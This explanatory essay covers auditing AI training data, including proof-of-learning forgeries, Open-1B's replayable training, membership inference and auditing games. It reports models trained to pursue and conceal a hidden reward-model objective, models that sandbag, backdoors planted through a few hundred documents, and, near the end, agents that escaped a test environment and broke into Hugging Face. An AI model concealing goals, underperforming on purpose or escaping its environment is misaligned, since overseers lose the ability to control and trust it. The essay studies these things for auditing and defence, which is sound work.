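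Shah and colleagues think people can get better at predicting such effects. A model seems to learn what sort of character would write the text, so a reviewer can ask what sort of character that would be. Knowing what to look for helps. Draganov and colleagues tried their checks on two later datasets from Betley's group, one that gave a model a Hitler persona and one about Israeli dishes. A language model given a description of the problem flagged every planted example in both. Word counts flagged every planted example in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about dishes.

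Without such a description the task is much harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither frontier models nor human annotators could effectively spot the signals behind unintended behaviours or predict the results. It proposes estimating the results from the dataset and the base model before training. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal values on the test questions, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. An auditor can record those values only if the developer has published the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning.

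One proposed defence is to penalise the model during fine-tuning for moving too far from its original behaviour, which can keep narrow misbehaviour from spreading. Feng and colleagues found that these penalties strengthen subliminal learning, so a developer who uses one to limit the effects of bad code could make the model more likely to learn a hidden preference from the same data.

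## Can anyone prove that the released weights came from the published data?

Every audit described so far assumes that the developer trained the model on the corpus it published. Releases don't normally include proof of this. A developer could train on backdoor examples, test questions or pirated books and deliberately leave them out of the public files. Someone could also upload the wrong version of a dataset by accident, and outsiders might never notice.

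An auditor can gather evidence that a model was trained on the published text, for instance by measuring how well it predicts that text. Ruling out training on other data is much harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would manage training data, gives the example of a developer that trains a model first on data it collected privately and then on the data it declares. Tests for the declared data would pass because the model was trained on it.

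Programmers use reproducible builds to check that a released program came from its published source code. Training doesn't normally allow this kind of check, because a rerun gives slightly different weights even if the developer has been honest.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

Computers store the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add a = 100, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4.

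- (a + b) + c: 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the result is 100.
- a + (b + c): 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, so the result is 101.

Training adds up long lists of numbers, and the common 32-bit format rounds each result to about seven digits, so the total can depend on the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the chip. A different model of GPU may therefore compute a slightly different gradient. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up over tens of thousands of steps.

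Most training software has a deterministic mode, in which repeating a run on the same machine gives the same result. This doesn't help an outsider with different hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got three types of Nvidia GPU to produce exactly the same weights, but only for models of up to 117 million parameters. Other checks have had to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit to some extent.

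### Proof-of-learning

The first of these tolerant checks had a different purpose. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show that they had done the work of training it. The owner keeps a log with a checkpoint every k steps, a record of which data each step used, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with the next checkpoint in the log. The log passes if

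distance(W′, W_{t+k}) < δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the usual hardware noise and much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the stretches of training where the weights moved furthest, on the theory that a forged log would contain suspiciously large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

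About five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) refuted this claim by describing ways to forge a log with less computation. In one, the forger places fake checkpoints along a line from some starting weights to the stolen ones, so close together that each is within δ of the next. The forger then alters the training examples slightly until they hardly move the weights. When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the weights stay almost where they were, which is close enough to the next fake checkpoint to pass.

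The method's seven inventors and one new colleague then examined the attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it depended on a loose setting. In one experiment the attackers had chosen 100 steps between checkpoints, with a tolerance of 10 percent, and a verifier could defeat them by choosing a shorter interval. But the team also devised attacks that worked across settings and took a fraction as much computation. A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest updates can steer the verifier towards harmless ones. The team concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks train.

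Proof-of-learning is also meant to stop a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training, which isn't quite what an auditor of training data needs. A developer hiding part of its corpus has already paid for one training run and might be willing to pay for a second to make its false account convincing.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to catch that developer. They start from the same kind of log but add a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every stretch of the run. It relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just read. For a document d and a checkpoint, they compute

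memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

On average, the score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document and then slowly falls. Each checkpoint should therefore fit the data the developer says came just before it. The team trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and saw this pattern in it and in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters.

The test catches several kinds of forgery. Invented checkpoints don't show the jump. If a developer glues the start of one run to the end of another, the later checkpoints show no memorization of the earlier data. The verifier can also put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose 2 percent of the documents declared for a stretch of training show jumps as small as those in the lowest tenth of held-out documents. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so a tenth of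 them should fall in that range. If the developer had skipped more than 20 percent of the stretch, those documents alone would have pushed the figure above 2 percent.

A second rule prevents the developer from inventing a different dataset afterwards. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number into one seed, and uses the seed to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed and therefore both of these, so a fake dataset would produce an order that doesn't match the checkpoints.

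When the verifier samples 1 percent of the data, these tests add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. A serious gap is that the verifier can't measure how well the model remembers undisclosed documents. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent of program code to one part of the training, the memorisation test did not detect it. However, the weights moved further than usual during that part, and repeating that part of the training exposed the addition.

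A few hundred planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but they would probably not change the weights enough to stand out from the hardware noise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small copyright violations. The method would also miss a small change the developer made directly to the weights. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed depends on having all the data before training starts, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training.

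### How Open-1B makes every step repeatable

In September 2026, Gensyn, a company that builds tools for running AI on many independent machines, released a model designed to remove the noise altogether. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, trained 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in such a way that anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. The process works like this:

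1. The arithmetic follows one fixed order. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds up every sum in the same sequence on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. It also removes smaller differences between chips. For example, some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere.
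2. The data forms a single stream. A seed determines the order of the documents, and the software cuts them into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Adding or removing GPUs changes which one reads a window but not which windows belong to a step.
3. The machines combine their gradients in a fixed pattern. Within each machine, the software adds the GPUs' gradients in numerical order. It then adds the machines' totals in pairs, and the pairs' totals to each other.
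4. After every step, the software computes a hash from the data, gradients, weights and optimizer state, which is the running record that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.
5. Every 100 steps, it saves a checkpoint.
6. To audit a step, an outsider runs Gensyn's audit program on one machine. It does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another, adds the gradients in the original pattern, updates the weights and compares the hash with the published one.

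The auditor no longer has to decide how much difference is acceptable. If the developer had added even one undisclosed document to a step, the replay would almost certainly give different gradients and a different hash. The starting weights also come from the published seed, so the developer couldn't have begun with a model already trained on private data.

Gensyn got early practice with this when engineering problems interrupted the run several times. Each time, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and compared the hashes with those from before the interruption.

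### What exact arithmetic costs

The run took 29.5 days on six machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. That is about 34,000 GPU-hours, or about $68,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. Donaghy and colleagues report that RepOps was about five times slower than PyTorch, the standard software. On the same six machines and with the same model design, RepOps processed 217,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.14 million for PyTorch.

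These figures exclude hashing, which the released run did at every step. Hashing took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step and reduced the speed to 169,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the run would have taken about four days. Gensyn expects to eliminate most of the hashing overhead by moving the work onto the GPUs.

The team reduced the slowdown by doing most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers. On a single machine, the 8-bit version of RepOps was 7 times slower than PyTorch, while the usual 16-bit arithmetic made it 12 times slower. The team also trained a 16-bit PyTorch copy on the same data in the same order. By the end, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2, or about 22 percent in perplexity.

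Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where Ai2's OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9 after pretraining. The OLMo model was trained on ten times as many tokens, so exact arithmetic contributed to the gap only indirectly, by making a longer run too expensive. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, Open-1B scores 25.9 and the OLMo model 26.9. Many of the behaviours that auditors care about don't appear in models this weak. If exact arithmetic had also slowed Olmo 3's training fivefold, that training would have cost nearly $14 million instead of $2.75 million.

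### How many steps do outsiders have to replay?

The run has 80,957 steps. Most of them cover 4.72 million tokens, with smaller steps at the start and larger ones at the end. To cheat, a developer could add secret documents to a single step and carry on honestly from the resulting weights. Every other step would then replay correctly, and an auditor would have to pick the false one to notice anything. If auditors replay n steps chosen at random and m steps are false, then

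chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/80,957)ᵐ

The table also suggests that a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes for a typical step at the speed Gensyn measured on one machine.

| Steps replayed | One false step (%) | Ten false steps (%) | 100 false steps (%) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 12 | 71 | $500 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 73 | over 99.9 | $5,000 |
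| 40,000 | 49 | 99.9 | over 99.9 | $21,000 |
| 80,957 (all) | 100 | 100 | 100 | $42,000 |

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who trained on a large undisclosed dataset, because that would affect thousands of steps, but poor at catching a small backdoor. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, the 250 planted documents came to about 416,000 tokens, less than a tenth of one typical Open-1B step. It is unclear whether a backdoor planted in a single step would survive the rest of the training, but it would have a better chance near the end of the run. A developer who spread the documents over 100 steps to be safe would be much easier to catch.

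The costs in the table assume that the auditor can start at any step. But to replay a step, the auditor needs the exact state of the model just before it, and Gensyn publishes checkpoints only for every hundredth step. Unless the audit program can get that state in some other way, someone who wants to check step 12,350 has to start at step 12,300 and replay 50 others first. It makes more sense to check whole blocks of 100 steps. There are 810 of these, and each would take one H100 about a day and cost about $50.

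One H100 would need about 2.4 years to replay the whole run, and a laptop far longer, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify different steps. The volunteers would need some coordination, because if each picked a block at random, they would check about 5,900 blocks on average before covering all 810. A well-funded organisation could instead rent enough GPUs to replay everything for less than the original training cost, but everyone else would have to trust that organisation.

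Volunteers could lie too, or certify a step without running it. Anyone can check a reported hash mismatch by replaying that step, but a reported match is only as reliable as the person who sent it, so several people who don't know each other should check each block. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind RepOps, discusses a similar problem for customers who pay others to train a model. In its scheme, a referee resolves disputes between trainers, which works if at least one trainer is honest. *Verde* warns that trainers who rent from the same data centre might all suffer the same fault, and that people need to be paid for taking part.

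The Open-1B paper, released with the model, doesn't report how many steps outsiders have certified. Anyone who relies on the scheme should look for that number first, because the published hashes are only Gensyn's claims until someone else replays the steps behind them.

### What matching hashes leave open

If volunteers had replayed all 80,957 steps and every hash had matched, they would know which text the model was trained on, but that text could still be harmful. Open-1B's data comes from four public collections, with two thirds of it from a filtered web crawl called DCLM-Baseline. Gensyn relied on the collections' existing filtering and added only a few simple filters. If someone had planted documents in the crawl to create a backdoor, every honest replay would reproduce it, just as rebuilding XZ would have reproduced its backdoor.

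An auditor can be certain which documents went into training, but predicting what a model learns from them is difficult even when people can read every example. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

The guarantee also covers only pretraining, because Gensyn released only a base model. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed datasets, so the same approach should work for them. Reinforcement learning would be harder, because the auditor would also have to reproduce every answer the model wrote during training. Gensyn has a tool that makes a model's answers identical on different hardware, which would solve part of this problem. But a developer that updates the weights while the model is still writing answers, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, would also have to record exactly when each update happened.

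RepOps is probably the weakest point at present. Donaghy and colleagues released the code for training and evaluating the model but describe the RepOps library as proprietary. According to Gensyn's documentation, its tool for reproducible answers, which also uses RepOps, downloads some proprietary components from the company's servers.

If everyone replays the steps with the same closed library, matching hashes show that everyone ran the same program, but not that the program does what Gensyn claims. As with Thompson's compiler, a hidden flaw in the library would affect every auditor's machine in the same way. An auditor could repeat a step in PyTorch and check that the result is close, which would expose a crude manipulation but not a subtle one. Matching hashes from a library that another team wrote to the same rounding rules would be more convincing.

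Software updates can also interfere with verification. One update to Gensyn's answer tool changed the last bits of a common operation's output, so some receipts that users had saved as evidence may no longer pass with the current version. Gensyn advises users to check old receipts with the old software. For Open-1B, someone would have to keep the exact version of RepOps used in training available for as long as anyone might want to audit the model.

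### Proofs for developers who keep their data private

All the methods above require the developer to show its data to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true, for instance that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that its weights came from training on a dataset with a certain hash while keeping both the weights and the dataset private.

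In practice, this is far too slow for a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years, and each of them involves far more arithmetic than a VGG-11 step.

Liang and colleagues prove something easier. The last three letters of the name stand for "proof of training", but their method proves how well a finished model does on an auditor's test:

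1. The auditor and the developer agree on what to measure, such as the loss on a set of texts.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model and sends the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

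Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check it in under half a second. These times are for inputs of 512 tokens and cover the model's main operations, which the team measured separately. The proof applies to a copy of the weights that the developer has rounded to whole numbers, so an auditor would want some assurance that the rounded copy behaves like the original.

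This could be useful for closed models. A developer could prove a benchmark score on questions it had never seen, or an auditor could test whether the model predicts a particular copyrighted text suspiciously well. But the proof doesn't show where the weights came from. A model with a backdoor would pass as long as the auditor's texts didn't include the trigger.

Secure hardware offers another way to make claims about training itself. Some processors and GPUs contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with that key, a step called attestation. For a training run, the signed statement could link the hashes of the dataset and code to the hash of the finished weights. Anyone could check the signature with the manufacturer's public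 key. Training would run much faster than with a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the ordinary arithmetic.

Researchers are still working out how to make such evidence trustworthy. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss ways for outsiders to verify claims about AI systems without full access to them, including secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation. With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. The developer also keeps the chips in its own building and has the time and motive to tamper with them. A large run uses thousands of chips, and the signed statements have to account for all of them, or the developer could do undeclared training on any left out.

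Even a perfect signature or proof would show only that the weights came from a dataset with a certain hash. An auditor would still need to search the dataset to find out whether it contains a test question or someone's medical records. The developer could allow this without handing over the data by running the auditor's search program on the same secure hardware and publishing the signed result. The auditor could then check for problems they had thought of, but couldn't browse the data for unexpected ones.

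## How much does open data add to testing the finished model?

Searching a corpus, comparing checkpoints and replaying training steps take time and money that an auditor could spend asking the finished model more questions. Users interact only with the finished model, so it isn't obvious that examining the data is worth the effort. Several contests have compared auditors with different kinds of access, but very few let anyone use the training data on its own.

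### Are a model's answers enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access adds the weights, the values the model computes internally and the ability to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers how the developer made and deployed the model, including the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. A closed model usually allows only black-box audits, an open-weight model allows white-box audits, and a fully open release adds much of the outside-the-box material.

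Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need more than a model's answers. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so auditors test what occurs to them and may miss a backdoor. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. A bad answer also doesn't reveal its cause. They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. Asking the model questions can only turn up instances of this. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the values computed inside the model, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

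Their case for training data is weaker. They cite audits, including Thiel's, that found hateful or abusive material in public datasets, and argue that data helps auditors trace faults and judge copyright claims. That is reasonable, but these audits didn't measure how many more faults auditors find in a model when they have its training data.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access, which lets auditors query a model and see its answers, as the minimum for an informative audit, and ask when auditors need more. The answers are evidence about the system people actually use. Auditors can easily repeat their questions, the method works whatever is inside the model, and the developer risks less than by granting deeper access.

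Faults rarely harm users unless they affect the model's answers, so a thorough enough outside test would in principle find most of what users care about. Privacy and copyright are exceptions, since copying a medical record into the training data may be unlawful even if the model never repeats it. In practice, outside tests can miss faults that appear only in unusual circumstances or that the model has learned to hide.

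### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known contest on this is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran at Anthropic and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. The aim was to write whatever reward models would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. (A reward model is a program, trained on preferences, that scores answers during reinforcement learning.) Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain how the training worked:

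1. The model read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for needless decimal places.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught it to exploit most of these biases. The researchers held five back to see whether it would exploit them too.
3. Further training taught it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

An auditor might soon notice that the model puts chocolate in recipes for no good reason. It is harder to work out that this habit and dozens of others have one cause.

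Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used unusual prompts, searches of the data, and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal values. The fourth team could only question the model through a programming interface and did not find the objective.

This result supports deeper access, but it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because every winning team had both. The data was also unusually helpful because the invented documents described the biases in plain English, so someone who searched for the model's odd habits could find text explaining them. A developer that creates such a fault by accident won't have written a description of it.

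Automated auditors have since replayed the game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When many investigators worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Anthropic says the keys to winning were interpretability and a search that finds training text by meaning instead of exact wording. It developed the investigator on the same game, so the rates may overstate how well the investigator would do on other tests.

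The biases of the open replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, are harder to find from outside. When Marks and colleagues prompted their model to continue a third-person description of its own odd behaviour, 11.4 percent of samples revealed information about the biases. In the replication this almost never worked. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game themselves, but they published the training data along with the model, so someone could now run the missing experiment, in which one group of auditors gets only the data and another gets only the weights.

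### What happens when auditors get only the data

The closest study to that experiment concerns fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model on their own examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI auditor could tell eight harmful fine-tuned models from five harmless ones. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave a risk score.

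The table includes the AUC, which measures how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught at 1% false alarms (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.563 |
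| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4 | 0.761 |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1 | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 20.3 | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6 | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to what the data contained | 47.7 | 0.865 |
| The full set of tools | 56.2 | 0.811 |

The auditor did far better when given only the data than when allowed only to question the model. Many of the harmful models behaved well unless a request had a particular form, and an auditor who hadn't seen the data was unlikely to guess that form. The data was most useful as a guide to testing. When the auditor already had the data and could question the model, adapting the standard test to the data raised the share of harmful models caught from 35.6 to 47.7 percent.

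The middle column is noisy because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is a single audit. More tools didn't always help, partly because the auditor also found real, unintended weaknesses in some of the harmless models. Data alone revealed much less when the harmful examples were a small part of an otherwise harmless dataset, or when the fault came through subliminal learning. These were fine-tuning datasets, which an agent can sample or have summarised in full. Nobody has done a comparable test with a pretraining corpus.

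### Outside tests that recover the training data

The strongest evidence for testing from outside comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

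Auditing succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs that used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write the openings of many texts for the model to continue. Tools that read internal values helped with some models, but did worse overall than the best tools that didn't. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

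The investigator's tools didn't include the training data, but the best ones seem to have worked partly by getting the model to produce text resembling it. The continuation tool asked models that had learned their behaviour from documents to write documents, and it did best on those models, at up to 87 percent. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this in conversation. When another tool had the model write the user's next message, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. An auditor with the training conversations could have just looked at who the users were. The data is public, so others can test how much it would have helped.

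Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had auditors look for models that hid their abilities. The auditors could retrain the models but didn't know how they had originally been trained, and they classified only two of five correctly.

### What can replace access to the model?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can stand in for another. They trained a small neural network, the probe, to do an auditor's job, and varied three things:

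- a, how much of the model the probe sees, from the answer alone to token probabilities and then the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation
- q, the number of queries
- c, the size of the probe, as a measure of computing

They then recorded the best performance P(a, q, c) at every point on the grid. If P stays the same when access (a) falls and queries (q) rise, queries can replace access.

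| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing |
| Detect a developer that passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the inside |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

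In the first task, full access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. In the second task, the probe did no better than chance when it was given only the answers, regardless of the number of queries.

Lie detection gives the clearest measure of how far more data can replace access to a model's hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations, the AUC was 0.92. Without hidden layers, it was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing access. Deeper layers added very little. However, the probes generalized poorly to other kinds of lie. Those with full access and the most conversations averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and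 0.67 on other kinds, and extra conversations sometimes made performance on other kinds worse.

The title can mislead readers interested in open corpora, because "data" in this study means queries to the model and its responses. The results therefore don't measure how useful training data is to an auditor. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding access to training data in future work. Their grid would suit that question well, since a researcher could vary how much of a public corpus the auditor sees.

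### Guessing what was in a closed corpus

When a developer keeps its corpus private, auditors can try membership inference, which tests from a model's outputs whether a given text was in the training data. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. The simplest test therefore computes the loss L(x) on a text x and calls x a member if the loss is low. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so other tests try to correct for this:

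- The reference test subtracts the loss of another model, giving L(x) − L_ref(x).
- The compression test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression.
- The neighbourhood test compares x with slightly altered copies of itself.
- The Min-K% test looks only at the least probable tokens in x.

To find out whether such a test works, researchers need texts that were certainly in the training data and similar texts that certainly weren't. Outsiders have neither for a closed model. Researchers have both for Pythia, because its developers trained it on the Pile, a public dataset with separate portions held out for testing.

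In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried all five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On Wikipedia pages, scientific papers, forum discussions and general web text, the AUC was always below 0.6. On the full Pile, the best test reached 0.558 with the largest model. Only GitHub code gave clearly better results, up to about 0.72.

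One reason is that a language model is usually trained on each document only about once, among billions of others, and so retains little of it. The tests worked better on models trained for several passes over their data. Another reason is that text left out of the training data can still overlap with it. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia pages also occurred somewhere in the training text.

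Earlier studies had reported much better results. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the non-members in those studies being newer than the members, so a test could succeed by recognising newer text. This mistake would have been hard to detect without an open corpus, because the tests seemed to work.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used a stronger test that requires training many comparison models. The test worked on pretrained models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference tests can succeed if the auditor combines evidence from many documents.

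### Testing whole collections with a known error rate

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, build on that idea and add limits on the rate of false accusations. This would matter to a publisher that wants to take a list of copied papers to court. The method works like this:

1. Split each document into passages and compute several membership scores for each. Combine them with weights fitted on documents whose status the auditor already knows.
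2. Compare each passage with passages from known non-members. Its p-value is roughly the share of those that look at least as suspicious.
3. Combine the p-values p₁ … p_J of a document's J passages into T = (1/J) · Σⱼ cot(π · pⱼ).
4. Compare T with the scores of n other known non-members. If k of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1).
5. To judge a whole collection, test whether its scores are distributed differently from those of the non-members.
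6. To list individual documents, sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the last position r where the p-value is at most r · q/m, and list every document up to there. On average, at most a share q of the list should be wrong.

The formula in step 3 gives great weight to a single passage with a very low p-value. If one of eight passages has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, T is about 40, whereas if all eight have 0.1, T is only about 3. This weighting suits long documents, where the model may have memorised one paragraph and little else.

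The last two columns of the table are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them members, with q set at 10 percent.

| Text and model | AUC for single documents | Collections flagged (%) | Members listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, in Pythia 6.9B's pretraining | 0.76 | About 75 to 100 | Under 10 |
| Synthetic web text, in fine-tuning of Pythia 2.8B | 0.85 | 97 to 100 | Under 33 |
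| Medical questions and answers, in fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 100 | About 75 |

An auditor can often tell that a model trained on some of a publisher's papers without being able to identify more than a few of them. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the model trains on it repeatedly. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the model made ten passes over the web text and only two over the medical records.

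The error limits hold only if the known non-members resemble the documents under test. When the team used too many long answers as non-members for the medical records, the share of false accusations rose above 10 percent in one setting. The method also needs token probabilities and some documents with known status, which a developer with a closed corpus may not provide. Niu and colleagues propose using old public texts as likely members and texts written after the model's release as non-members. That would reintroduce the difference in dates that distorted the results of earlier studies, and they leave correcting for it to future work.

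Membership inference is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) points out that private text used in this kind of training affects the model only indirectly, through rewards, so there may be no memorised wording to detect. An auditor with access to an open corpus doesn't need these statistical methods and can search for the text directly.

### Which questions need the data?

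Training data is hard to replace when the question is about the data itself. An auditor needs it to establish that it contained a leaked benchmark or a private record, and above all to show that it did not contain something. Training data is also hard to replace when repairing a model. Influence functions can suggest which documents caused a behaviour, but only if the auditor has the documents to score.

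When auditors are studying a model's behaviour, open data mainly saves them work. They can use it to decide what to ask the model, then check their suspicions against its answers. The amount of work saved depends on the fault. Sycophancy and flattery show up in ordinary conversation, so a few hundred good questions will probably find them sooner than a search of six trillion tokens. Egler and colleagues' auditor gained most from reading the data when a behaviour needed a particular trigger.

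Open training data helps much less with testing deployed agents. An agent's behavior depends on its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards, none of which are in the corpus. The contests above didn't test this, because their models classified inputs or answered questions rather than acting on other systems.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. To reconstruct such an incident, investigators need the logs of what the agents did and a way to run the same model again. Training data might then help explain why the agents acted as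 they did, for instance if a reward program had given high scores to similar behaviour.

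## Why do so few developers publish their data?

Most companies disclose very little about their models' training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores each company's main model on 100 yes-or-no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, with an average of 41 points, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the team kept just 9 of the old questions unchanged and made several others stricter.

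Twenty of the questions concern data. They are among 34 about the resources behind a model, which also include computing, code and cost. IBM earned all 34 points, but the average was 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney got none, so none of these five companies can have satisfied more than three of the data questions.

A company can score well without publishing its training data. Most of the data questions require only a description, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. The two closest to what an auditor needs are whether any third party has direct access to the data and whether the developer describes it well enough for others to rebuild it. None of the 13 companies adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

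The index doesn't cover non-profits such as Ai2, and Nvidia and Microsoft declined to take part. One company that declined argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to other businesses. That is hard to believe, since the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses.

### Copyright

A developer that trains on copyrighted text in private may be able to defend this as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. If the developer also posts the text online, it is distributing copies, which is much harder to defend. Posting the text also makes it easy for authors to find out whom to sue.

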